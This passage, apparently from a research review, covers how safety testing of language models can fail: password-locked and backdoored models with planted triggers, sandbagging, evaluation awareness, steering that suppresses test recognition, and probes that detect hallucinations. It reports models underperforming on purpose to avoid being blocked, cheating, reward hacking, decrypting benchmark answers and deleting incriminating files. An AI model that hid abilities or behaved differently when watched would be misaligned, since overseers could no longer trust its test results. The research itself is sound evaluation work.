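Revealing an ability sometimes takes further training. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, reviews experiments with "password-locked" models, which Greenblatt and colleagues trained to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations often restored the hidden ability. Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompting alone was enough on multiple-choice questions. On a programming task, however, only further training worked for a model whose ability researchers had suppressed in a different way. Researchers hid the abilities in these test models on purpose, and other abilities may be easier or harder to bring out. Still,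 a tester who tries only prompts has weak grounds for claiming that a model lacks an ability.

### A trigger that is rare in tests and common in use

Srivastava gives distribution shift a precise form. Suppose a model behaves safely unless the input contains a trigger. In Hubinger and colleagues' experiment, for example, the trigger was a prompt that gave the year as 2024. The quantities are:

- ε, the probability that a test input contains the trigger;
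- δ, the probability that an input in real use contains it;
- L, the difference in average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it;
- m, the number of test inputs, which the tester draws at random.

The tester sees only outputs and tries to estimate the average harm in use. The model might be the triggered one or a safe one that behaves identically on every other input. Whatever method the tester uses, the expected error in the worse of these two cases is at least

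(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

The factor (1 − ε)ᵐ is the probability that none of the m tests contains the trigger. If none does, the tester sees the same results from both models and must give the same estimate for both. The models' true levels of harm differ by at least δL, so that estimate must be wrong by at least δL/2 for one of them. Srivastava's proof is less direct and loses another factor of two, so its bound is valid but a little loose.

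Suppose that one test input in a million contains the trigger (ε = 10⁻⁶), compared with 1% of inputs in use (δ = 0.01), and that the model always fails on the trigger and never otherwise (L = 1). After 10,000 random tests, there is still a 99% chance that the tester has not seen the trigger. The bound on the error is then only about 0.25 percentage points, but a tester who has not seen the trigger can't tell a model that never fails from one that would fail a million times in 100 million conversations.

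By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, a tester who wants a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once needs

m ≥ ln(20)/ε ≈ 3.0/10⁻⁶, or about 3 million tests.

Even then, one bad output would show only that the trigger exists. The tester would still have to find out how common the trigger is in real use.

Real models satisfy the bound's assumptions to different degrees. Srivastava constructs a worst case and writes that the results do not imply that typical trained models have such triggers. The bound assumes that the triggered model behaves exactly like the safe one on every other input, whereas many real failures probably leave signs on similar inputs that a tester could follow up. The spatial puzzle that 15 models failed suggests that testers can't count on such signs. The bound also assumes that a bad output on a triggered input is always recognisable as bad, which makes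 the tester's task easier.

The most important assumption is that the tester can't sample from real use. A developer with records of how people used an earlier model can draw test inputs from those records, which brings ε closer to δ. If both are 1%, about 300 random tests give a 95% chance of encountering the trigger at least once.

Testers can also choose each input based on earlier answers. Srivastava's bound is then (εL/4)(1 − mε). It applies when the trigger is so well scattered that every input the tester might choose has the same chance of containing it. But such a trigger is, on average, just as rare in use as in testing. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the bound is at most 0.000025% of L, which would matter only for the most catastrophic failures.

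Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a trigger that is common in use but that even a clever tester is unlikely to find. Each input contains two strings, and the model misbehaves only if applying a secret function to the second string produces the first. Anyone with the function's key can produce such inputs at will, while a tester without it has practically no chance of finding one. This is a real concern if someone might have planted a backdoor, but there is little reason to expect ordinary training to produce such a trigger.

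### Why failing a test does not prove inability

Mahran's argument concerns absence claims, and it would apply even if testers could draw inputs from real use. It starts by grouping all possible inputs so that two inputs share a group if the model can't tell them apart. Mahran calls this grouping the model's partition. The one axiom is that a model's output depends on an input only through its group, so the model must respond identically to any two inputs that it can't distinguish. (Where outputs are partly random, Mahran counts the random seed as part of the input.)

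Suppose the code reviewer sees two versions of a login program, one of which leaks information about the password by taking slightly longer to reject a guess that is nearly right. If the reviewer gives the two versions different verdicts, it can tell them apart. If it gives both the same verdict, a tester who knows the correct verdicts will see that one is wrong, but can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the reviewer was unable to distinguish the versions or could distinguish them and chose to give the same verdict anyway.

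In general, a model that draws every distinction a weaker model draws can reproduce that model's behaviour exactly. If it does, no test of outputs can tell the two apart. Mahran concludes that behaviour can show that a model draws a distinction, but can't show that it doesn't unless the model cooperates. A safety case that uses only behaviour to show that a model lacks an ability therefore depends on the assumption that the model is cooperating.

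If a model might hide a dangerous ability during tests, finding nothing doesn't fully rule that ability out. Suppose, using invented figures, that testers start with a 50% probability that a model has the ability. They think that a model with the ability would hide it perfectly with probability 10%, and that they would otherwise be certain to find it. A model without the ability never shows it, so if the tests find nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/1, which lowers the probability that the model has the ability to about 9%. More tests can't lower it further, so testers would need a reason to think that perfect concealment is less likely.

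Mahran also warns against treating poor performance as a sign of concealment. A perfect imitator passes every test that its target would pass, while a weak model that conceals nothing fails wherever it misses a distinction the tester can see. A detector that flags failures may therefore flag the weak model and miss the imitator. To measure this error, testers would need to include weak models that conceal nothing when they score a detector.

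The result proves only that a perfect imitation exists, not that a given model could compute one in practice. The model would have to know which mistakes its target makes, and a tester could find any slip. To interpret a slip, though, the tester would need some idea of how an honest weak model behaves. A model's ability to draw fine distinctions is also weak evidence of what else it can do. A program that copies its input distinguishes every input from every other but cannot solve any problems.

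Testers can also change the model and test it again. Mahran describes an experiment in which Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' weights. Noise normally makes a model worse, but it significantly improved models that had been instructed to underperform, in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. According to Mahran, the decision to underperform depends on a smaller part of the input or weights than the skill does, so noise disrupts it first. There is less evidence for models that underperform without being told to. It comes from one model, Mistral Large, which had read a developer's note containing an incentive to do badly. Two noisy versions of it scored 100% on 30 maths problems, up from 66.6% without the noise.

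### Searching for failures

Adversarial search can improve on random tests by looking for failures deliberately. People or other models repeatedly adjust their prompts to make the model misbehave. According to Jones and colleagues, this method can mislead by finding failures so rare that no user would ever meet them, or by missing common ones because the search explores the wrong kind of prompt or gets stuck.

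Training a model on the failures that a search finds makes the next search harder, but perhaps not by much. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, researchers did this with a filter meant to keep injuries out of generated text. Afterwards, people with a search tool took 26 minutes to find a failure, up from 13. At that pace, one person would still find about 18 in an eight-hour day. Wu and Hilton add that defences against one search method generally transfer poorly to another, so a model that resists current attacks may still fail against new ones.

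Jones and colleagues also tried to make the search more efficient. A tester with a fixed budget can generate many prompts with a cheap attacking model or fewer with an expensive one. Their forecasts correctly identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were correct 79% of the time.

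### Replaying real conversations

Developers can also test a model on real conversations instead of invented prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with one OpenAI model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Other models then checked these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and counted the known kinds. Because the conversations were real, the new model was less likely to recognise them as a test. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four releases in the GPT-5 series.

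Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with what the models did after release. Across several releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while a set of prompts that had caused trouble before predicted it in 7. The estimated rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

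For GPT-5.4, the simulation did only about as well overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same, because many rates hardly changed between models. The simulation was better mainly where a rate had changed a lot, which is also where a developer most needs a warning.

One forecast was far too low. "Calculator hacking", a behaviour that exploits a flaw in the model's training signal, occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, 21 times the forecast rate of 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. They estimate that with a perfect environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. If so, better engineering of the simulated environment could fix much of the problem.

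Audits by models can also catch kinds of misbehaviour that nobody listed beforehand. In a retrospective test, Williams and colleagues show that their audit would have exposed calculator hacking in the earlier GPT-5.1 before its release. They set the detection threshold for new behaviours at about 0.003% of traffic, which is also the upper bound that the rule of three gives after 100,000 replies without the behaviour. A behaviour just below that threshold could still appear nearly 3,000 times in 100 million replies.

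The audit depends on graders that can recognise misbehaviour. Mahran cites evidence that AI judges give a model higher scores when its mistakes resemble their own, so a model from the same family may be a poor auditor. The main study also left out business customers, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and people who didn't allow OpenAI to use their data. Those groups probably account for some of the most consequential uses. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) therefore presents the method as a complement to targeted tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

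Outsiders can do a rougher version of this without private records. OpenAI measured how often its models misbehaved on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and used those rates to predict the rates in real use. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a very rare one, but usually not to tell whether a new model is twice as bad as the old one.

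### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Some failures are too rare to appear in any affordable sample, however realistic it is. Jones and colleagues' forecasts, which extend a curve through the ten highest probabilities in a test set, are meant for these. Let p(n) be the highest probability of a bad answer that one should expect among n prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximum values, suggests that for many populations

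−ln(−ln p(n)) ≈ A + B ln n

when n is large, where the test set determines the constants A and B. In practical terms, each tenfold increase in n shrinks −ln p(n) by the same factor.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts gets a bad answer 0.1% of the time, and the worst of 1,000 prompts gets one 1% of the time. If p is the worst prompt's probability of getting a bad answer, −ln p has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst of 10,000 prompts will get a bad answer 4.6% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 13% of the time. A developer can thus predict a prompt with a 13% rate after finding only prompts with rates of 1% or less.

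Jones and colleagues' forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time across the sample sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low, the dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts. Jones and colleagues' method also worked for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, though a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

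*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) examines how such forecasts go wrong. Random noise usually makes them too high, while a bend in the curve can make them too high or too low. They tend to be too low when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, such as Srivastava's trigger. The paper proposes training a model so that its worst failures follow a more predictable curve, and reports much better forecasts with little or no loss of safety or performance. This should reduce errors caused by the curve's shape, but it can't correct for kinds of input missing from the test set.

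Earlier work tried to estimate very small probabilities directly. Wu and Hilton took language models that were tiny by current standards, with one, two or four layers, and estimated how often random inputs of a specified kind would lead to a particular next token. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They determined the true probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

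The more accurate approach was importance sampling, in which Wu and Hilton drew more of the inputs that push the model towards the rare token. If the search finds no inputs that produce the token, the estimate will be close to useless. Angell and colleagues later applied the same principle to outputs.

Wu and Hilton's alternative can estimate the probability of a rare output token without finding any input that produces it. It records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two parts, and recombines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the rare token appears only when both parts are extreme, and each part is extreme once in 10,000 inputs. The method will estimate the probability at 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, even if both parts were never extreme in the same real sample.

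That calculation is right only if the parts are independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the method guarantees only that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. If the parts tend to be extreme together, the true probability could be far higher than the estimate. Wu and Hilton found that the method beat random sampling but did worse than importance sampling. They remained interested in it because it might work for failures that no search can find.

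Newer methods work on full-sized models and need only their outputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) tested one such method on ten open-weight models and two frontier models. It found prompts that made them use extreme amounts of computing resources and estimated how often this would happen. The estimate still depends on which reference population of prompts is chosen.

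## Tests that the model recognises as tests

A test with enough of the right inputs can still mislead if the model recognises it as a test and acts differently. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, has become common in leading models. Interpretability may be more useful here than anywhere else in testing, because researchers can try to suppress the recognition inside the model and rerun the test.

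### Why more tests do not help

Suppose a model fails at rate a when it takes its situation for a test and at rate b when it doesn't. Let r be the share of test inputs that it takes for tests, and s the share of inputs in real use that it takes for tests. Then

failure rate in tests = r × a + (1 − r) × b,

failure rate in use = s × a + (1 − s) × b.

Suppose, as an invented example, that r is 90%, s is zero, and the model fails 2% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test but never when it does. Testers will measure a failure rate of about 0.2%, however many tests they run, while users will experience 2%. If the model recognises every test, the results give no information about b. In Srivastava's terms, the trigger here is the absence of any sign of a test, which is rare in testing but present in almost all real use.

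A tester who knew r could allow for it, but models don't always state what they recognise. Asking a model may create the awareness the tester is trying to measure, because a question such as "Does this look like a test?" mentions testing (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, 2025). The answer can also be a poor guide to what the model represents internally. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), reworded prompts made a model's answers about its situation less accurate than guessing, yet a probe trained only on the original wording still had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the reworded prompts.

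### How often models recognise tests

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, its 2025 report on tests of the model, gives three measurements of how often Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be in a test. The rate was about 13% in conversations run by Anthropic's automated auditor, 16.6% in scenarios from the UK AI Security Institute, and 58% in those from Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception. The three groups used different scenarios, so these rates aren't directly comparable. Both outside groups found much lower rates in earlier models, with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 in the UK tests and 22% for Claude Opus 4.1 in Apollo's. But when the UK institute asked Sonnet 4.5 directly to tell tests from real use, it did about as well as its predecessors, so asking directly would not have revealed the increase.

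Anthropic now also looks for awareness of being tested that a model doesn't state. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the model's awareness to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into readable text, can also detect unstated awareness.

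Other developers' models show the same trend. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that within months Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the US level.

Some of this awareness comes from training that has nothing to do with safety. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined part of the training of the company's o3 model, in which rewards for solving tasks made it more capable. On tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. That share stayed at zero on tests of skill, so the model had not started to mention alignment tests everywhere.

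Schoen and Nitishinskaya also tracked a broader behaviour they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about graders, rewards or oversight outside the scenario. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test but was rare in real use, where reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. The models and measures differ, but the contrast suggests that s is far smaller than r.

It may be hard to prevent a model from recognising tests by cleaning its training data. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a short training run for which Apollo had removed examples that mentioned being in a test. The model still mentioned being tested more often as training went on.

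### Better or worse behaviour under test

Apollo and OpenAI edited a model's chain of thought to find out whether awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Covert misbehaviour increased when they deleted passages about being in a test and decreased when they inserted such passages from other runs. Deleting the passages didn't remove the whole effect of awareness, and Hobbhahn suggests that the model may still be aware without stating it.

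One line in a prompt saying that a model is being tested may be enough to change its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that invited cheating. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work is tentative and was done in a couple of days, and the comparison covers a single environment.

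In these cases, a test makes the model look safer than it is. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs of a web-search benchmark in which the model recognised the test and decrypted the benchmark's answers. In another case, o3 learned that a high score on a set of questions would block its release. Metagaming on this test rose from 23.5% of runs at the end of the training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied to 54.5% in the released version of o3. Misaligned actions, which here meant deliberate underperformance, rose from 1.7% to 10.8% of runs.

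Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared tests with real use on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six OpenAI models they studied behaved worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's true objective or a false one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The gap between test and real behaviour was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the objective. For instance, a model may take a warning for part of a puzzle and think that the test rewards getting past it.

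So testers can't correct for awareness with a fixed safety margin, because they don't know in advance which way awareness has shifted the result. And if Hsu and Arnesen are right about the cause, r is too crude a measure. Two models may recognise a test equally often but behave differently because they differ in what they infer it is testing.

### Repairing a test from the inside

If a model represents "this is a test" as a direction in its activations, researchers can try to remove that direction and see what the model does without it. The procedure usually goes like this:

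1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they suggest a test. One of Anthropic's pairs was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".
2. Record the model's activations on both halves at a chosen layer, and subtract the averages: v = (mean on test-like prompts) − (mean on use-like prompts).
3. Score new prompts by how far their activations point along v, averaged over all tokens, and check that tests score higher than real use on prompts that played no part in building v.
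4. Run the safety test again while changing each activation x to x − αv. The strength α must be large enough to have an effect and small enough that the model still writes sensibly.
5. Count how often the model misbehaves with and without the change.
6. Repeat with random directions of the same length, since any hard push on the activations might disrupt good behaviour.

Nguyen and colleagues carried out the first three steps on Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model. Their probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for a simple rule based on prompt length and 0.598 for one based on the number of special characters. The probe's score is probably slightly too high, because the researchers used the same dataset to pick the best of the model's 80 layers, but the margin over the simple rules is large. Similar directions seem to be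 widespread. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports them in six open-weight models of 7 to 49 billion parameters, and in one model family they were present before any training as an assistant.

A probe like this is useful even if nobody uses it to steer the model. Nguyen and colleagues ran theirs on four sets of prompts that researchers use to test for deception. It classed 37% of the prompts in one set as test-like, and 81%, 94% and 100% in the others. A tester could rewrite the scenarios that the probe flags before relying on results from them.

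Changing the model's behaviour proved harder. Nguyen and colleagues instructed the same model to do badly on 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then measured how much of the loss each intervention recovered:

recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6).

Steering with the probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, and steering with features from a sparse autoencoder recovered at most 25%. Adding a line to the prompt to make the model think it was in real use recovered 83%, bringing accuracy back to about 51%. One of the better features, at 21.8%, represented Japanese emoticons, so the features' modest success may have had little to do with recognising tests. The experiment was also a hard one for this kind of steering, because the model had been instructed to underperform, and removing its awareness of a test would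 not remove that instruction.

Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, built a model organism in which awareness of being tested did drive the behaviour. They trained a model on documents stating that it uses Python type hints (notes marking what kind of value a variable holds) during tests but not in real use. Other documents stated that a particular cue always means a test. Further training reinforced the use of type hints in tests. The model then wrote more type hints in tests than in real use, and steering it during a test made it behave as it did in real use.

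Hua and colleagues took their steering direction from the original model, before any of this training. If a model might have learned to disguise its recognition of tests, an evaluator could likewise take the direction from an earlier version that had not yet learned to do so. However, the experiment only tested a harmless behaviour, the use of type hints, and the researchers knew what behaviour they were trying to recover.

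Editing the prompt is simpler than steering and sometimes works better. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that outputs a marker when its situation looks like an evaluation. Telling the model in the prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, and no steering direction did as well. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. A capable model may also discount such statements or treat them as a sign of a test, whereas steering doesn't depend on the model accepting anything in the prompt.

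### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic used the method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model, before releasing it. The researchers first compared an early version of the model with the final one and found that features for fake, fictional and machine-generated text had become more active on safety tests. They then chose to suppress ten of these features and four directions derived from contrasting prompts.

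The main test consisted of 100 scenarios that tempt the model into misconduct, such as deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, but it stated that it suspected a test in more than 80 of the scenarios. On its own, this result is weak evidence about how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test, because fewer than 20 responses contained no stated suspicion. Even 20 responses without misconduct would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%.

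Suppressing any of the 14 directions reduced stated awareness. Suppressing some of them also produced misconduct, at a rate of at most 8–9%. Ten random features reduced awareness less and produced no misconduct. Anthropic repeated the experiment on two other tests:

| Test | Stated awareness without steering | Misconduct without steering | Highest misconduct with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation scenarios (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
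| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved in about 11% of the temptation scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage ones. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, but that it has also improved in other ways. Both conclusions seem right to some extent. The same steering made an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 behave much worse, sometimes worse than Sonnet 4 on the temptation scenarios, so the later training apparently added some good behaviour that doesn't depend on recognising tests.

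The samples are small, so a rate of 8 in 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The comparison with random directions is also weaker than it looks. Anthropic matched the random directions in length to the ten chosen features, but not to the four directions from contrasting prompts, so a larger effect from one of those four might only reflect its greater length. And with only ten random directions, an eleventh would have the largest effect about one time in 11. Still, several chosen directions produced misconduct and none of the random ones did, which strengthens the comparison.

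Steering shows what a feature can do, which may differ from what it does when nobody intervenes. Anthropic therefore checked whether the features' ordinary activity predicted misconduct across 1,000 responses from the earlier version. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity predicted misconduct better than chance, but weakly, so the features explain only a small part of the model's normal behaviour.

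Anthropic could explain the result without assuming that the model was scheming. Recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. But the consequence for someone relying on the test is the same, because the model may behave worse in a real situation that lacks the reminder.

The method has since become a regular part of Anthropic's testing. Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. In June 2026, its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. For Mythos 5.2, however, cheema complains that Anthropic gave the 43% figure with little or no estimate of how awareness changes what the model does. The figure gives a rough value for r in the formula above but no value for b, so it isn't enough to correct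 a test result.

### What a repaired test still leaves open

Steering may change more than the model's awareness of being tested. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete incriminating files, but it deleted them when researchers suppressed a direction representing testing. It did so without reasoning about whether it should, which is unusual when the model misbehaves without steering. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have made the model take whatever actions were available or damaged its reasoning. Another case is harder to explain this way. When researchers suppressed the feature for fake content, the model wrote that using certain data violated policy and then used it, so it had not lost track of the rule.

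Results from Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, are a stronger reason for doubt. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports trying four of the steering strategies from Anthropic's system cards on it. Only the contrast between fiction and reality worked, and it changed the model's harmfulness as well as its awareness of being tested. A new steering direction could raise or lower awareness, but it reduced harm at every strength. If two directions both change awareness but affect harm differently, a tester can't attribute either effect on harm to awareness alone.

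These side effects could cause a false alarm if a steered model misbehaves because its judgement has deteriorated. They could also hide a real danger, because the model may become too confused to do something dangerous that it would otherwise do. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports that steering Llama-3.1-8B caused modest losses on general ability tests, and that random directions had none of the effects that the real direction had on three other tasks, which is reassuring for that model at that steering strength.

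The direction may also track the format of prompts. Tests tend to contain more structure, such as lists and answer choices, and Nguyen and colleagues' probe mistook some real users' maths questions for tests. If the direction tracks only format, a model could still recognise a test by its content after researchers suppress the direction. This may matter most for the strongest models, since *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that larger models rely more on context. Researchers can check whether the direction tracks format by giving both prompts in each pair the same format, and by testing whether the direction still works on new wording.

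*Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) discusses a cautious model with bad aims that behaves as if it is being tested unless it is certain that the situation is real, and misbehaves only then. Making such a model less suspicious might not be enough to reveal its aims, because it would still not be certain.

Testers can instead make their scenarios more realistic, as Anthropic recommends. Williams and colleagues do this by replaying real conversations, but ordinary conversations probably contain few of the extreme situations found in temptation scenarios. Invented scenarios take work, and a model's false beliefs can make them unconvincing to it. Hobbhahn recalls that testers had to rewrite a scenario because one of OpenAI's o4-mini models rejected the idea of a successor called o5 and responded that the next model had to be GPT-5. Hobbhahn also worries that any remedy might only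 hide a model's awareness without reducing its ability to recognise tests.

Steering also doesn't add any test scenarios. If a steered model passes all 100, its failure rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three, and that bound applies only to similar situations and to a model with altered activations. To confirm that the steered model behaves as the ordinary model would in use, researchers need to know how the ordinary model behaves there. Hua and colleagues knew because they had planted the behaviour, but nobody knows this for a real model that has a rare opportunity to do something dangerous.

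## Checking predictions by examining the model's internals

In steering experiments, researchers change a model and then repeat a test. A probe can instead read the unmodified model's activations during every answer, including answers to prompts that no tester thought of. If the readings reliably separated right answers from wrong ones, they would protect users even where the tests had missed a problem. Their accuracy depends on the kind of error and on how far the questions differ from those used to train the probe.

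### Flagging errors as the model writes

Language models sometimes invent names, dates and citations, which researchers call hallucinations. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag hallucinations as the model writes. They collected long factual answers from several models and had Claude Sonnet 4 check each name, date and reference by searching the web. They then trained a simple probe to predict the resulting labels from the model's activations at each token. For a stronger version, they also trained small additions to the model's weights, which can change what the model writes.

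The AUROCs below are for Llama-3.3-70B. The medical and maths questions were not used in training. The uncertainty measures use either the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens or how much its repeated answers differ in meaning.

| Method | Trivia | Long factual answers | Medical answers | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best uncertainty measure | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Simple probe | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
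| Stronger probe | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Asking the model whether it had made something up worked fairly well for trivia (0.81 to 0.89) but poorly for sentences in long answers (0.58 to 0.68). The 2026 paper *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* similarly found that activations were the best source for detecting confabulations, which contain no verbal sign of doubt, and that the model's wording was the worst.

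With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the genuine items in medical answers, the stronger probe caught 71% of the invented ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 7 for a flag and about 0.32 for no flag. If 10% of items are invented, an unflagged item has a 3.5% chance of being invented, but more than half of the flags will be false alarms. Obeso and colleagues don't think this is good enough for practical use. When they made a model stop and decline to answer whenever the probe's score was too high, reducing errors meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. The labels were also imperfect. In a check with planted errors, the labelling process found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

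On short answers, the advantage of probes is less certain. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 500 trivia questions and compared them with the probabilities each model assigned to the tokens of its own answer. The probabilities did better in all five models with at least 410 million parameters, by up to 0.10. Obeso and colleagues had about 25,000 labelled answers, which may explain much of the difference. But their simple probe also did slightly worse than an uncertainty measure on trivia with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B (0.92 against 0.94).

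A broader comparison also gives mixed results on whether access to activations improves detection. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, from trivia to code. For Llama-3.2-3B, the model's stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.58, and comparing several answers to the same question gave 0.68 to 0.69. One detector that used activations reached 0.75 and another scored only 0.57. Methods that used activations averaged 0.66, about the same as methods that read only text.

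### Probes on unfamiliar questions

Li and colleagues trained and tested their detectors on the same datasets, but users of a general-purpose model will ask questions from outside those datasets. A probe may do well in training by picking up something that merely correlates with correct answers, such as their length, and then fail when that correlation no longer holds.

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) tried to remove cues such as answer length. They appended "True" or "False" to each of the model's answers and trained a probe to predict whether the appended word was accurate. Each word appeared equally often with right and wrong answers, so an answer's length did not help predict the label. The probe had to combine the appended word with whatever the model represented about the answer.

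The new probe for Google's Gemma-2-2b did about as well as an ordinary one on the trivia dataset used for training (0.76 against 0.77). On two new datasets, the ordinary probe fell to 0.65 and 0.54, while the new one scored 0.74 and 0.65. Across three small models, the new probes beat ordinary ones in five of six such comparisons, with scores between 0.57 and 0.74. The labels may not explain all of the improvement, because the two probes also read activations at different positions. The improved scores are still too low for anyone to rely on the probe alone.

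Larger models give somewhat better results for factual questions. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues read the activations of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters after the question but before the first word of the answer. Probes trained on general trivia predicted success on a range of other knowledge datasets better than the models' stated confidence did, but they did poorly on questions that required mathematical reasoning. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) also found that probes for truth generalise much worse when judging a statement takes a few more steps.

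Obeso and colleagues' simple probe, which achieved 0.86 on maths, read the written solution, while Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe had only the question. This may explain their different results, since a model may not represent whether it will succeed until it has done some of the work. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some support for this: models' stated confidence was more accurate after answering than before, with the largest improvement in mathematics.

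### Right answers that rest on shortcuts

If a model reaches a correct answer by a shortcut, that answer is weak evidence that its next one will be correct. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that evidence from the model's internals could reveal such cases before the shortcut fails.

One example is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers found that models could often give the right label after seeing only one of the two sentences. For instance, if most sentences containing "not" in a dataset belong to pairs labelled as contradictions, a model can score well without comparing the two sentences. It would then fail on pairs where this pattern doesn't hold.

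Researchers found this problem by removing a sentence and looking at the outputs, so the discovery isn't a success for interpretability. It shows that a shortcut works on a dataset, but not that a model given both sentences uses it. Lee and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Srikanth and Rudinger in which such models did not necessarily use the shortcut. Internal evidence could help by showing whether the first sentence affects the verdict in the way a real comparison would require.

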